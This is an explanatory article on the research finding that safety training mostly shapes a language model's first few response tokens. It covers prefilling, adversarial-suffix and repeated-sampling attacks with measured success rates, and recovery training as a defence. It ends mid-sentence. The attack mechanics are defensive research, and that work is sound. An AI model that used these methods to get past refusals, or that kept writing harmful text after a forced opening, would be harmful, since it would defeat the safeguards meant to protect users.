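# Shallow safety alignment: the finding that safety training mostly shapes a model's first few tokens

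## What shallow safety alignment means

Safety alignment is shallow when the training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests has changed little beyond the first few words of its responses. The model has learned to open with a refusal, but if a response starts some other way, the model continues much as it would have without safety training. The term comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), a paper by eight researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, first released in June 2024. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2025) named it one of that year's three Outstanding Papers, from an initial pool of 36.

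### How a model comes to refuse

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

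π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π is the model and the vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first depends on the earlier tokens, and the calculation is the same whether the model generated those tokens or someone else inserted them.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes how it may respond to a question by repeating it or inventing more questions. It also doesn't consistently refuse harmful requests. It learns to do so through further training, usually in two stages.

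In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make each token of those answers more probable. Formally, training minimises −log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the answer. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains directly on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. For harmful requests, both methods favour refusals over harmful answers. The result is called the aligned model, and its refusals tend to start with one of a few stock phrases, called refusal prefixes,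 such as "I cannot" or "I apologize".

### Prefilling and KL divergence

Research on this subject relies mainly on two tools. The first is prefilling, which means fixing the first tokens of a model's response and letting the model continue from there. Developers do this for ordinary reasons, such as making an answer start in a particular format, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) noted in their preprint that Anthropic's Claude had an interface for it at the time. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can also do it. Prefilling lets an experimenter isolate the later factors in the product above, by testing how the model continues from a given opening regardless of whether it would have produced that opening itself.

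The other tool is per-token KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures, at one position in a response, how far two models' next-token probabilities differ. If P holds the aligned model's probabilities and Q the base model's, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)],

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of just two words, "Sorry" and "Sure". Suppose that at the first position the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), which in natural logarithms comes to about 0.37. If at some later position the aligned model gives 0.6 and 0.4 where the base model gives 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005. Identical probabilities give zero.

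Qi and colleagues calculate this difference along the text of a harmful answer. They give both models the same request and the same first tokens of the answer, then compare the models' predictions for the next token. Repeating this at each position shows where safety training has changed the predictions. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives the size of the difference but not its direction, so a high value late in a response could mean that the aligned model has become either safer or worse there.

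### The test for harmful answers

The paper tests safety with HEx-PHI (Human-Extended Policy-Oriented Harmful Instructions), a set of 330 requests from an earlier paper that shares three of its authors. Qi, Zeng and colleagues introduced the set in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), with thirty requests in each of eleven categories taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The categories range from malware and fraud to political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so "harmful" here means contrary to a company's rules, and some of the requests are much milder than others. The compilers left out three prohibited uses, including legal and medical advice, because OpenAI's models mostly answered such requests anyway. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

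GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 5, using the policy, the request and a scoring guide. A 1 means the model declined, a 4 means the response contains explicitly prohibited material but does not directly give the user what they asked for, and a 5 means full compliance. In the paper on shallow alignment, only a 5 counts as harmful. The share of 5s is called the harmfulness rate when the model is not under attack and the attack success rate (ASR) when it is. Because responses that score 4 are excluded, a low ASR does not show that a model produced nothing objectionable.

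To check the GPT-4 judge, four of the 2023 paper's authors scored 400 answers themselves. Their agreement with the judge on the exact five-point score was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the judge ranked the answers in much the same order as they did. When Qi and colleagues reduced the scale to harmful or not, the kappa rose to 0.79. That result does not carry over exactly to the later paper, which uses a newer version of GPT-4 and sets the threshold for harmful at 5 instead of 3.

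The judge is still much better than the simpler method of searching responses for phrases like "I'm sorry". In the 2023 comparison, a keyword search could count a fully harmful answer as safe because it contained the word "illegal". The keyword method would be especially misleading in research on refusal prefixes, since it would count a response that opens with a refusal as safe even if harmful content followed.

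### Shallow and deep

Qi and colleagues call a model's safety alignment shallow when safety training changes the base model's output probabilities mainly "over the very first few output tokens", which is enough to produce a basic refusal. They don't specify how many tokens count as "few". Under this definition, depth is a matter of degree and is always relative to the base model.

An extreme case shows why this could matter. Let h be a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ its first token. Suppose training reduces the probability of h₁ to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest of the answer, given h₁, at 1. The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model will never produce it on its own. But if h₁ is supplied some other way, the model is certain to produce the rest.

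Suppose the first harmful token has a probability of 0.001 and, once that token is there, the probability of a harmful continuation, whatever its wording, is 0.6. The overall probability is then 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006. Supplying the first token raises it to 0.6, a thousand times higher, without changing the model's weights.

An ordinary safety test would probably miss this. If a tester put each of the 330 HEx-PHI requests to such a model once, the expected number of harmful answers would be 330 × 0.0006, or about 0.2. The paper's default settings would make harmful answers even rarer, because they sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 60 per cent of the probability, which would normally exclude a token with a probability of 0.001. A shallowly aligned model can therefore look safe before release and fail as soon as anything makes it begin an answer differently.

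A model with deep safety alignment would be unlikely to continue a harmful answer after any number k of harmful tokens, or at least up to some large k. In practice, if it somehow started a harmful answer, it would break off and return to refusing. If the first harmful token in the example still has probability 0.001, but the probability of continuing from it drops from 0.6 to 0.01, the overall probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.0006 to 0.00001. That difference is too small to detect in a test of 330 requests. But when the first token is supplied, the probability of a harmful continuation is 0.6 for the shallowly aligned model and 0.01 for the deeply aligned one.

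Shallowness depends on where in a response training changed the probabilities, while depth depends on what the model does after a bad start, so the two are not exact opposites. A model could differ greatly from its base model at the fiftieth token and still write harmful text there. A base model that already tended to abandon harmful answers halfway would need no late changes to become deeply aligned. Evidence therefore has to include both the divergence between the models and their behaviour under prefilling.

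### Neighbouring ideas

Shallow safety alignment is easy to confuse with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). Under that hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases. Only 13 of the examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, but the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

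The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns what a model learns at each stage of training, whereas shallow safety alignment concerns position within a response. A model needs no new knowledge to stop and refuse at the fiftieth token, so a deeply aligned model could still fit the hypothesis. Qi and colleagues offer their findings as support for it, which seems fair for refusals, but the dispute has mostly been about other abilities. According to *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), *LIMA* and its successors mainly tested chat style, and so left open what later training does for reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial adjustments make up a large part of alignment, especially in safety, but not all of it.

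In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argued that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" had never had a precise meaning in the debate. They proposed measuring the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given level of performance. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and on some tasks a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results. They call their models "adapted" to keep their work distinct from the safety literature. A change that is small by their measure need not be limited to the first few tokens of a response.

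Lin and colleagues had the aligned version of Llama-2 answer 1,000 varied instructions and checked how the base model ranked each token the aligned model chose. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time, and the KL divergence between the models shrank as responses went on. Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether alignment training was needed at all, given that a good prompt could achieve much of the same effect. They compared the models on the aligned model's own answers. When those answers are refusals, agreement at later tokens is not worrying, because a base model given a response that begins "I cannot" will often continue the refusal. Late agreement is dangerous when the answer is harmful, and Qi and colleagues measured the models on harmful answers.

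"Depth" can also describe safety that survives later changes to a model's weights. Token depth concerns a model whose weights stay fixed while its response becomes harmful. A model can have one kind of depth without the other. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, but fine-tuning it on harmful data still undermined its safety.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had already observed in *Jailbroken* that an affirmative start can override a refusal, since pretraining strongly favours continuing a response over abruptly reversing it. Several known attacks exploited this effect before it had a name. Qi and colleagues claim a new unifying idea, that one property of current training helps explain why prefilling, adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimised to defeat a refusal), unusual sampling settings and fine-tuning can all undo refusals. They also argue that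 this property points to remedies. They write in the abstract that the problem "universally contributes" to these vulnerabilities, but in the introduction they expressly deny that it explains all of them. One likely exception is a failure that Wei and colleagues describe, in which a request arrives in an encoding that safety training never included. That failure starts with how the request is encoded, and the shallowness of the refusal is at most part of the cause.

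## Evidence that safety training changes mainly the first tokens, and why it does

The argument that safety alignment is shallow has three premises: a refusal prefix is nearly enough to make a model safe, aligned models rely on this shortcut, and little protection remains after a response's first few tokens. Qi and colleagues tested each premise on Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Both companies released base and aligned versions of their models, so the two could be compared.

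### A refusal prefix is nearly enough

Qi and colleagues gave the HEx-PHI requests to the two base models, first without a prefill and then with the response prefilled with one of five refusal prefixes. The table shows the share of answers that the judge scored as fully harmful.

| Prefilled opening | Base Llama-2-7B | Base Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
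| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

With no prefix, the aligned versions scored 0 per cent (Llama) and 2.1 per cent (Gemma). A few supplied words therefore gave a base model most of the safety of a trained one, and more explicit refusals worked better. Qi and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which a model learns that text which begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. Base models also produce some refusals without a prefix. The forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* describes a test of several base models on 100 harmful instructions, where many completions opened with stock refusal phrases.

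Base models also ramble, and a rambling answer scores below 5 just as a refusal does, so some of the "safe" answers in the table may be useless rambling. But this was equally true without a prefix, so it can't easily explain the fall from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. The experiment shows that safety training could succeed by changing only the opening of a response, though not that real safety training works that way.

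### Aligned models appear to use the shortcut

On the same benchmark, the aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent. The shortcut would produce openings this uniform, but these figures don't measure anything about the rest of the response.

To measure the effect of safety training deeper into a response, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards in an earlier fine-tuning experiment. At each token of these answers, they computed the KL divergence between the aligned model and a model with no safety training. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Deep in a harmful answer, the two models predicted much the same next word.

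### Little protection remains past the opening

The prefilling test used the same harmful answers. Qi and colleagues gave the model the first k tokens of an answer and let it continue. They left out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) because doing so generally raises the attack success rate. For the aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat, that rate rose from 0 with nothing prefilled to 42.1 per cent with 5 tokens, 51.5 with 10, 56.1 with 20 and 57.0 with 40.

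Most of the rise in harmful answers came from the first five prefilled tokens, only a few words. But even after a long harmful start, the model often didn't give a fully harmful answer. The rate never approached 100 per cent, and it dipped to about 48 per cent at 80 and 160 tokens, which the shallow account doesn't obviously predict. The base model's rate was 68.6 per cent with nothing prefilled. By that rough comparison, the aligned model had lost most of its protection but perhaps not all of it.

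Newer models have the same weakness. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, prefilled longer openings and reported success rates of 90.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1 for Qwen-3-8B. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the oldest model in their test, was the most robust. Its rate was 23.0 per cent, little more than half of what Qi and colleagues found with five tokens. Rates clearly depend on the wording of the opening and on the test requests, so they don't compare well between papers.

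### How this would account for suffixes and repeated sampling

Prefilling requires control over the model's response, but other attacks could exploit the same weakness without it. Attackers can use an automated search to find an adversarial suffix, a string added to the end of a request. The search usually targets an agreeable opening because that is much easier to optimise for than the whole harmful answer. This would work poorly against a model that could recover from a bad opening, but the opening is most of what the attacker needs if the model is shallowly aligned. In Qi and colleagues' tests, suffixes succeeded on 36.5 per cent of HEx-PHI requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over the three most successful of ten runs.

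Repeated sampling needs no search. The attacker asks the same question many times, varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks tokens, and keeps the worst response. Suppose each response has a 2 per cent chance of lacking the refusal prefix, and 60 per cent of the responses without it are harmful. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.012, but the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the responses without the prefix were harmful, that chance would be about 1 per cent. The attack's measured success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat was 54.9 per cent.

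Both explanations are interpretations of attacks that other researchers had already found. If they are correct, training a model to recover from bad openings should also weaken these attacks, and it does.

### Is the decline specific to safety?

The KL profile is the weakest part of the evidence, because a similar decline appears on requests that don't involve safety. Lin and colleagues had seen it on ordinary instructions. Bach and colleagues measured the divergence on harmful requests and on everyday ones from a public instruction set, and it fell over the first 20 or so tokens in both cases. (They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 aligned model, so a little of the difference may come from the version change.) For a small Qwen model, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports an overall divergence between the base and aligned versions of 23.38 on benign prompts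 and 18.93 on adversarial ones.

One likely reason is that the start of a response is its least constrained part. A question can have many acceptable first words, but halfway through a sentence the context leaves any competent model fewer choices. *Nudging* (2024) supports this. It compared base and aligned models on ordinary questions and identified the positions where the aligned model's preferred token fell outside the base model's top three. At over 80 per cent of those positions, the base model gave its own top token a probability below 0.5, although it was that uncertain at only 11 per cent of all positions. Any further training, whether for safety or for politeness, would probably affect the start of a response most.

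Much of the divergence is also stylistic. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. Even on harmful material, these were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the tokens on which a model in safety training differed most from its teacher model. Safety-relevant tokens made up 29.0 per cent of the tokens and 48.3 per cent of the divergence. The rest of the divergence, about half, came from style and other noise.

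An aligned model would almost never write the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used, so the measurements at later tokens describe its behavior in a situation that rarely occurs. This is reasonable for studying attacks, which create that situation.

Only the consequence of the decline, then, is specific to safety. A model that agrees with the base model late in a harmful answer will finish that answer, whereas the same agreement late in a recipe is harmless. The prefilling results show this directly, and the KL profile adds only that the behaviour accompanies a lack of change in the later predictions.

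Some effect of safety training seems to survive past the first few tokens, but too weakly to decide what the model writes. Bach and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, at every step, lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This exaggerates whatever safety training had changed. With four harmful tokens prefilled, the ASR fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, and scores on general benchmarks barely moved. If the remaining differences had been purely stylistic, exaggerating them should not have stopped the harmful answers. It is less clear how far the effect extends, since after a four-token prefill the adjustment starts at the fifth token.

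### Why training would leave the later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues explain informally that standard training doesn't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely starts a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

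This explanation depends on such examples being almost absent from training. That is plausible for models of that generation, but Qi and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to Llama-2's training data. The explanation fits direct preference optimisation less well, because the rejected response may be a complete harmful answer, and training lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the late ones.

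Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the question into a theorem. Young assumes that training minimises

λ × E[Harm(y)] + D(P ‖ P_base),

where Harm(y) scores a complete response from 0 to 1, E is the average over the model's own responses, λ sets how much harm counts, and the second term penalises distance from the base model. Let hₜ be the harm to expect once the first t tokens are fixed. Young proves that position t contributes to the gradient of expected harm (the direction in which training moves the weights) exactly the covariance between hₜ and the sensitivity of the chosen token's log-probability to the weights. In other words, training to reduce harm acts on a position only so far as the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first k tokens already settle how harmful the response will be, later choices change nothing and their contribution is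 zero. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.

A response of two tokens is enough to see this. Let the first be "Sure" with probability p and "Sorry" otherwise. After "Sure", let the second be "here" with probability q and "okay" otherwise. If every response that starts with "Sure" has a harm of 1 and every other response a harm of 0, the expected harm is

p × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1] = p.

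The q has dropped out. Training can reduce harm by lowering p, and has no reason to touch q.

Suppose the model can still switch to a refusal at the second token after starting with "Sure", and does so with probability s, making the response harmless. The expected harm is then p(1 − s), where p is the probability of starting with "Sure", so the benefit of raising s is proportional to p. Raising s by 0.01 cuts the expected harm by 0.005 when p is 0.5, but by only 0.00001 once p has fallen to 0.001. Learning to refuse at the start therefore removes most of the pressure to learn anything further. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning.

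Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation, but the exact result requires an early prefix to determine the eventual harm completely. The prefilling results suggest that it doesn't, since Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a fully harmful answer only 57 per cent of the time after being given 40 harmful tokens. Young also proves a weaker version, in which the training signal at a position is smaller the less that position reveals about the eventual harm. That version seems safer to rely on.

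Real models also use the same weights at every position, so a change aimed at the first token can affect later ones. In an appendix, Young shows that this effect can raise the KL divergence past the harm horizon, but the change there is uncorrelated with harm. This leads to the prediction that, late in a harmful answer, an aligned model may differ from its base model without being any more likely to refuse. Testing the prediction would require measuring both the chance of a refusal and the divergence at each position. Bach and colleagues' result with exaggerated differences is some evidence against the strict form of the prediction, at least near the start of a response.

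Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, focus instead on what the base model can already do. They argue that it confidently continues a refusal once one has begun, so training on the later tokens of a refusal changes it little. They call this tendency to continue in the same direction autoregressive consistency. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is one minus the probability the model already gives that token, so a token at 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while one at 0.99 gets 0.01. They also prove that if every token past some point has a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε, the gradients there stay small throughout training, under both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

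Lyu and colleagues' own measurements fall well short of that condition. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, the probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the actual next token rose sharply after the opening, then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues note that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do, and present it as support for a softer version of their assumption. But a token with probability 0.5 still gets a push of 0.5, about half the maximum, and their bound is not useful when ε is that large. Their mechanism can explain why training changes the model's later tokens less, but hardly why it would change them almost not at all. It has one advantage over the explanations based on harm, because it also predicts the decline on benign text, where a base model is good at continuing a helpful answer too. Lyu and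 colleagues use the same idea to predict that inserting harmful text in the middle of a refusal can derail it.

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to the training process itself. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on less context and influence everything after them, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through the model. They define a measure of this but report no values for it in the body of the paper. Their assumption that later tokens get a weaker signal is also doubtful, because all these models are transformers, which process the tokens of a training text in parallel. The error at the two-hundredth token passes back through the same number of layers as the error at the first. If late positions were inherently hard to train, pretraining on long documents would suffer as well.

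The most convincing account combines two of these explanations. Harmful starts are too rare in training for the model to learn to abandon them, and the later parts of a refusal are too predictable to change the model much. Both imply that more of the usual training won't extend safety much past the first few tokens. Consistent with this, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals, and attacks that prefilled 25 harmful tokens still succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time.

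### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so the first tokens of the response are no longer the first tokens of the answer, and in principle the model has room to reconsider. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether four open models use that room: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict from each model's internal state at the first thinking token whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier ranked a refusal above a compliant response 84 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. Most of the signal appeared as the model finished reading the request, which suggests that the leaning towards refusal formed before the first token of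 the response.

Ri and colleagues also cut the thinking short at various points and sampled eight answers from each. After the first 20 per cent of the thinking, the eight answers mostly agreed on whether to refuse. Turning thinking on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, and no model became both less willing to answer harmful requests and less prone to refuse harmless ones. They acknowledge that deciding early isn't in itself a fault, since many requests are clear-cut. A fifth of a long chain of thought can also be far more than a few tokens. Their results show that these models seldom change course on their own, but not whether they could recover if someone forced a harmful start.

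Training can move the decision to later in the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before committing to an answer, and compares it with an unaligned model that also holds back its answer. The divergence between the two spreads across the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. This fits Young's softer result, since the largest changes come where harm is decided. It also suggests that the first tokens matter in ordinary chatbots mainly because that is where the chatbots decide.

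*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a reasoning model trained to think about safety diverges strongly from its base model throughout its responses to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. Older measurements lacked this contrast between harmful and harmless text. Safety training therefore doesn't have to change mainly the first tokens, though high divergence late in a response doesn't guarantee that the model would recover after starting a harmful response.

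## Training a model to refuse after a harmful start

Models may fail to abandon harmful answers because their training data almost never contains one that breaks off. To address this, Qi and colleagues added safety recovery examples, in which a harmful response runs for some number of tokens and then turns into a refusal.

### How recovery training works

Each example starts as a triplet: a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from a public set of prompts that testers had written to provoke bad behaviour, and made sure that none overlapped with their test sets. They generated the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful responses with a copy of that model fine-tuned to remove its safeguards.

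Each time a triplet comes up in training, the software draws a number k. Half the time, k is 0 and the example is an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, k is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and the model has to predict the refusal after seeing the request and the first k tokens of the harmful response. The refusal starts without any transition, often in the middle of a sentence.

The training loss has two parts, each averaged over its own data:

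0.2 × [−log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × [−log π(y′ | x′)]

The harmful tokens appear only to the right of the vertical bar, so training rewards the model for refusing after them, never for producing them. Suppose that thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.001. That word adds −log 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only about 0.1. At the start of a response, an aligned model might already give the same word a probability of 0.95, which adds about 0.05. The model therefore has far more to learn from late refusals than from early ones, which may be why 256 triplets were enough.

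In the second part, x′ is a harmless request from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and y′ is the answer that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave before the retraining. These examples help preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, because a model that started refusing everything would do badly on them. Each batch contained 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones. Ten passes through the triplets took only about 160 weight updates.

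### What it achieved

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after recovery training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are sets of harmful requests used in the papers that introduced the suffix and sampling attacks.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
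| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefilling result is the least surprising because the model was trained on that situation, although the test requests were new and a different model had written the harmful openings. The other rows are better evidence for the theory. Attacks that use suffixes or unusual sampling settings became much weaker even though training included neither, which is what we would expect if these attacks work largely by getting a harmful response started.

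Suffix attacks still kept about half their success rate on HEx-PHI. A suffix stays in the model's context for the whole response, so it may also interfere with recovery. Half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement could come from a stronger tendency to refuse at the start. Lyu and colleagues provide a control for prefilling attacks. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals, and it stayed highly vulnerable. They trained another copy on recovery examples made from the same data, and attacks that prefilled 25 to 100 harmful tokens succeeded only 4 to 21 per cent of the time. So more refusal training alone doesn't produce this resistance to prefilling.

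Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, applied the recipe with the same settings to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prefilling attacks with openings of 10, 20 and 40 tokens had succeeded 68.5 to 81.5 per cent of the time, depending on the length, and retraining cut this to 0.6 per cent at all three lengths. The retrained model is one part of their larger system, which sorts requests by risk and handles each group differently. The same attacks succeeded 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the time against the full system, so the retrained model resisted prefilling better on its own.

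The training did little harm to the model's general ability. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8 to 49.5. On five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, its scores changed by at most 1.3 points, and some rose.

### How far the protection reaches

Qi and colleagues repeated the training with different maximum lengths for the harmful text before the refusal. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of prefilling for each maximum length.

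| Latest cut in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained to recover only from harmful openings of up to five tokens resisted openings of that length well. With 40 tokens prefilled, the attack success rate was 41.8 per cent, about the same as for the model without this training with five tokens prefilled. Protection extends somewhat past the trained range and then fades. When training used openings of up to 100 tokens, protection still held with 160 prefilled, but these results don't show that the model learned a general rule to stop whenever its own answer is harmful.

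Raising the share of safety examples with a harmful start had a similar effect. When the share rose from 25 to 100 per cent, the attack success rate (ASR) at 160 tokens fell from 14.8 to 5.2 per cent, and the AlpacaEval score, which measures helpfulness, fell slightly from 51.2 to 48.7.

Some attacks don't depend much on how the model's answer begins. One that presents harmful requests as programming tasks succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time before recovery training and 53.5 per cent afterwards. A model can hardly back out of a harmful answer that it doesn't detect as harmful, and training on plainly worded answers may not help it detect one in code. Qi and colleagues say they did not intend the method to stop every attack.

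The researchers had no access to Llama-2's alignment data, so they had to retrain a finished model. They call this approach inherently suboptimal and expect better results from including recovery examples from the start of alignment training. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

### When harmful text comes later

Lyu and colleagues object that deepening safety alignment is not enough, because autoregressive consistency, the tendency to carry on in the same direction, can cause problems anywhere in a response. They had the model continue responses that began as genuine refusals and then, at a random point, turned harmful for 25 to 100 tokens. The table compares three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat, with ranges covering the different lengths of harmful text.

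| Training | ASR, harmful text after a partial refusal | ASR, harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
| Recovery examples | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Recovery from later harmful text | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |

Having already begun to refuse gave the model with ordinary training almost no protection. The earlier finding that a refusal prefix is nearly enough to make even a base model safe therefore holds only if nothing interrupts the refusal.

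The training in the last row targets the model's weak points. For each request, the software tries 32 random places in a refusal, inserting 50 harmful tokens at each. It then compares the model's probability of continuing with more harmful text to its probability of giving the most likely of four stock refusals. The model trains on the place where harmful text is most probable relative to the refusal, with the refusal as the correct continuation.

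The recovery-trained model in this comparison differed slightly from the original. Lyu and colleagues always cut the harmful response at 50 tokens and gave safety examples a weight of 0.5, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the cut up to 100 tokens and used a weight of 0.2. Lyu and colleagues' version failed 20.9 per cent of the time with 100 harmful tokens at the start. Qi and colleagues' version failed 4.5 per cent of the time with 80 tokens and 6.7 per cent with 160. The experiments aren't identical, but the narrower training probably accounts for some of the gap, so the 18 to 34 per cent may overstate the weakness of the original recipe.

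The test also changes two things at once, since the harmful text comes later in the response and follows a refusal. Either change could explain why the model fails.

These results extend the case for deep alignment more than they refute it. Qi and colleagues defined their goal in terms of answers that are harmful from the first token, and recovery training does help with those. But the results contradict the stronger idea that a model that can recover from a bad opening can recover from anything. Lyu and colleagues' method had mixed results when the harmful text came first. It was no better than recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat and worse on Gemma-2-9B-it (13.8 to 29.2 per cent, against 7.1 to 22.6), but it did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the longer openings (23.1 per cent against 29.0 at 100 tokens). In general, each kind of training protects best against the cases it contains,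 much as in the experiment with different cuts, so a developer would presumably want both.

Inserting text partway through a response takes the same kind of access as prefilling, so it gives an attacker little extra against an ordinary model. It becomes useful once a developer has protected the model against prefilling.

### Deepening alignment without recovery examples

Bach and colleagues try to finish what they regard as incomplete training. Their method starts from a "teacher" that exaggerates the differences between the aligned and base models. For every token, the teacher's score is 1.2 times the aligned model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's. Suppose the aligned model scores a refusing word and a complying word equally, at 2, while the base model gives them 1 and 4. The teacher gives them 2.2 and 1.6, which makes the refusing word about 1.8 times as likely as the complying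 one. The model learns to imitate this teacher. On harmful answers, it also pays a penalty equal to the squared scores of the 100 tokens that the base model most favours relative to the aligned one. (The penalty is a slightly odd choice. It pushes scores towards zero, which makes a token with a negative score more likely.)

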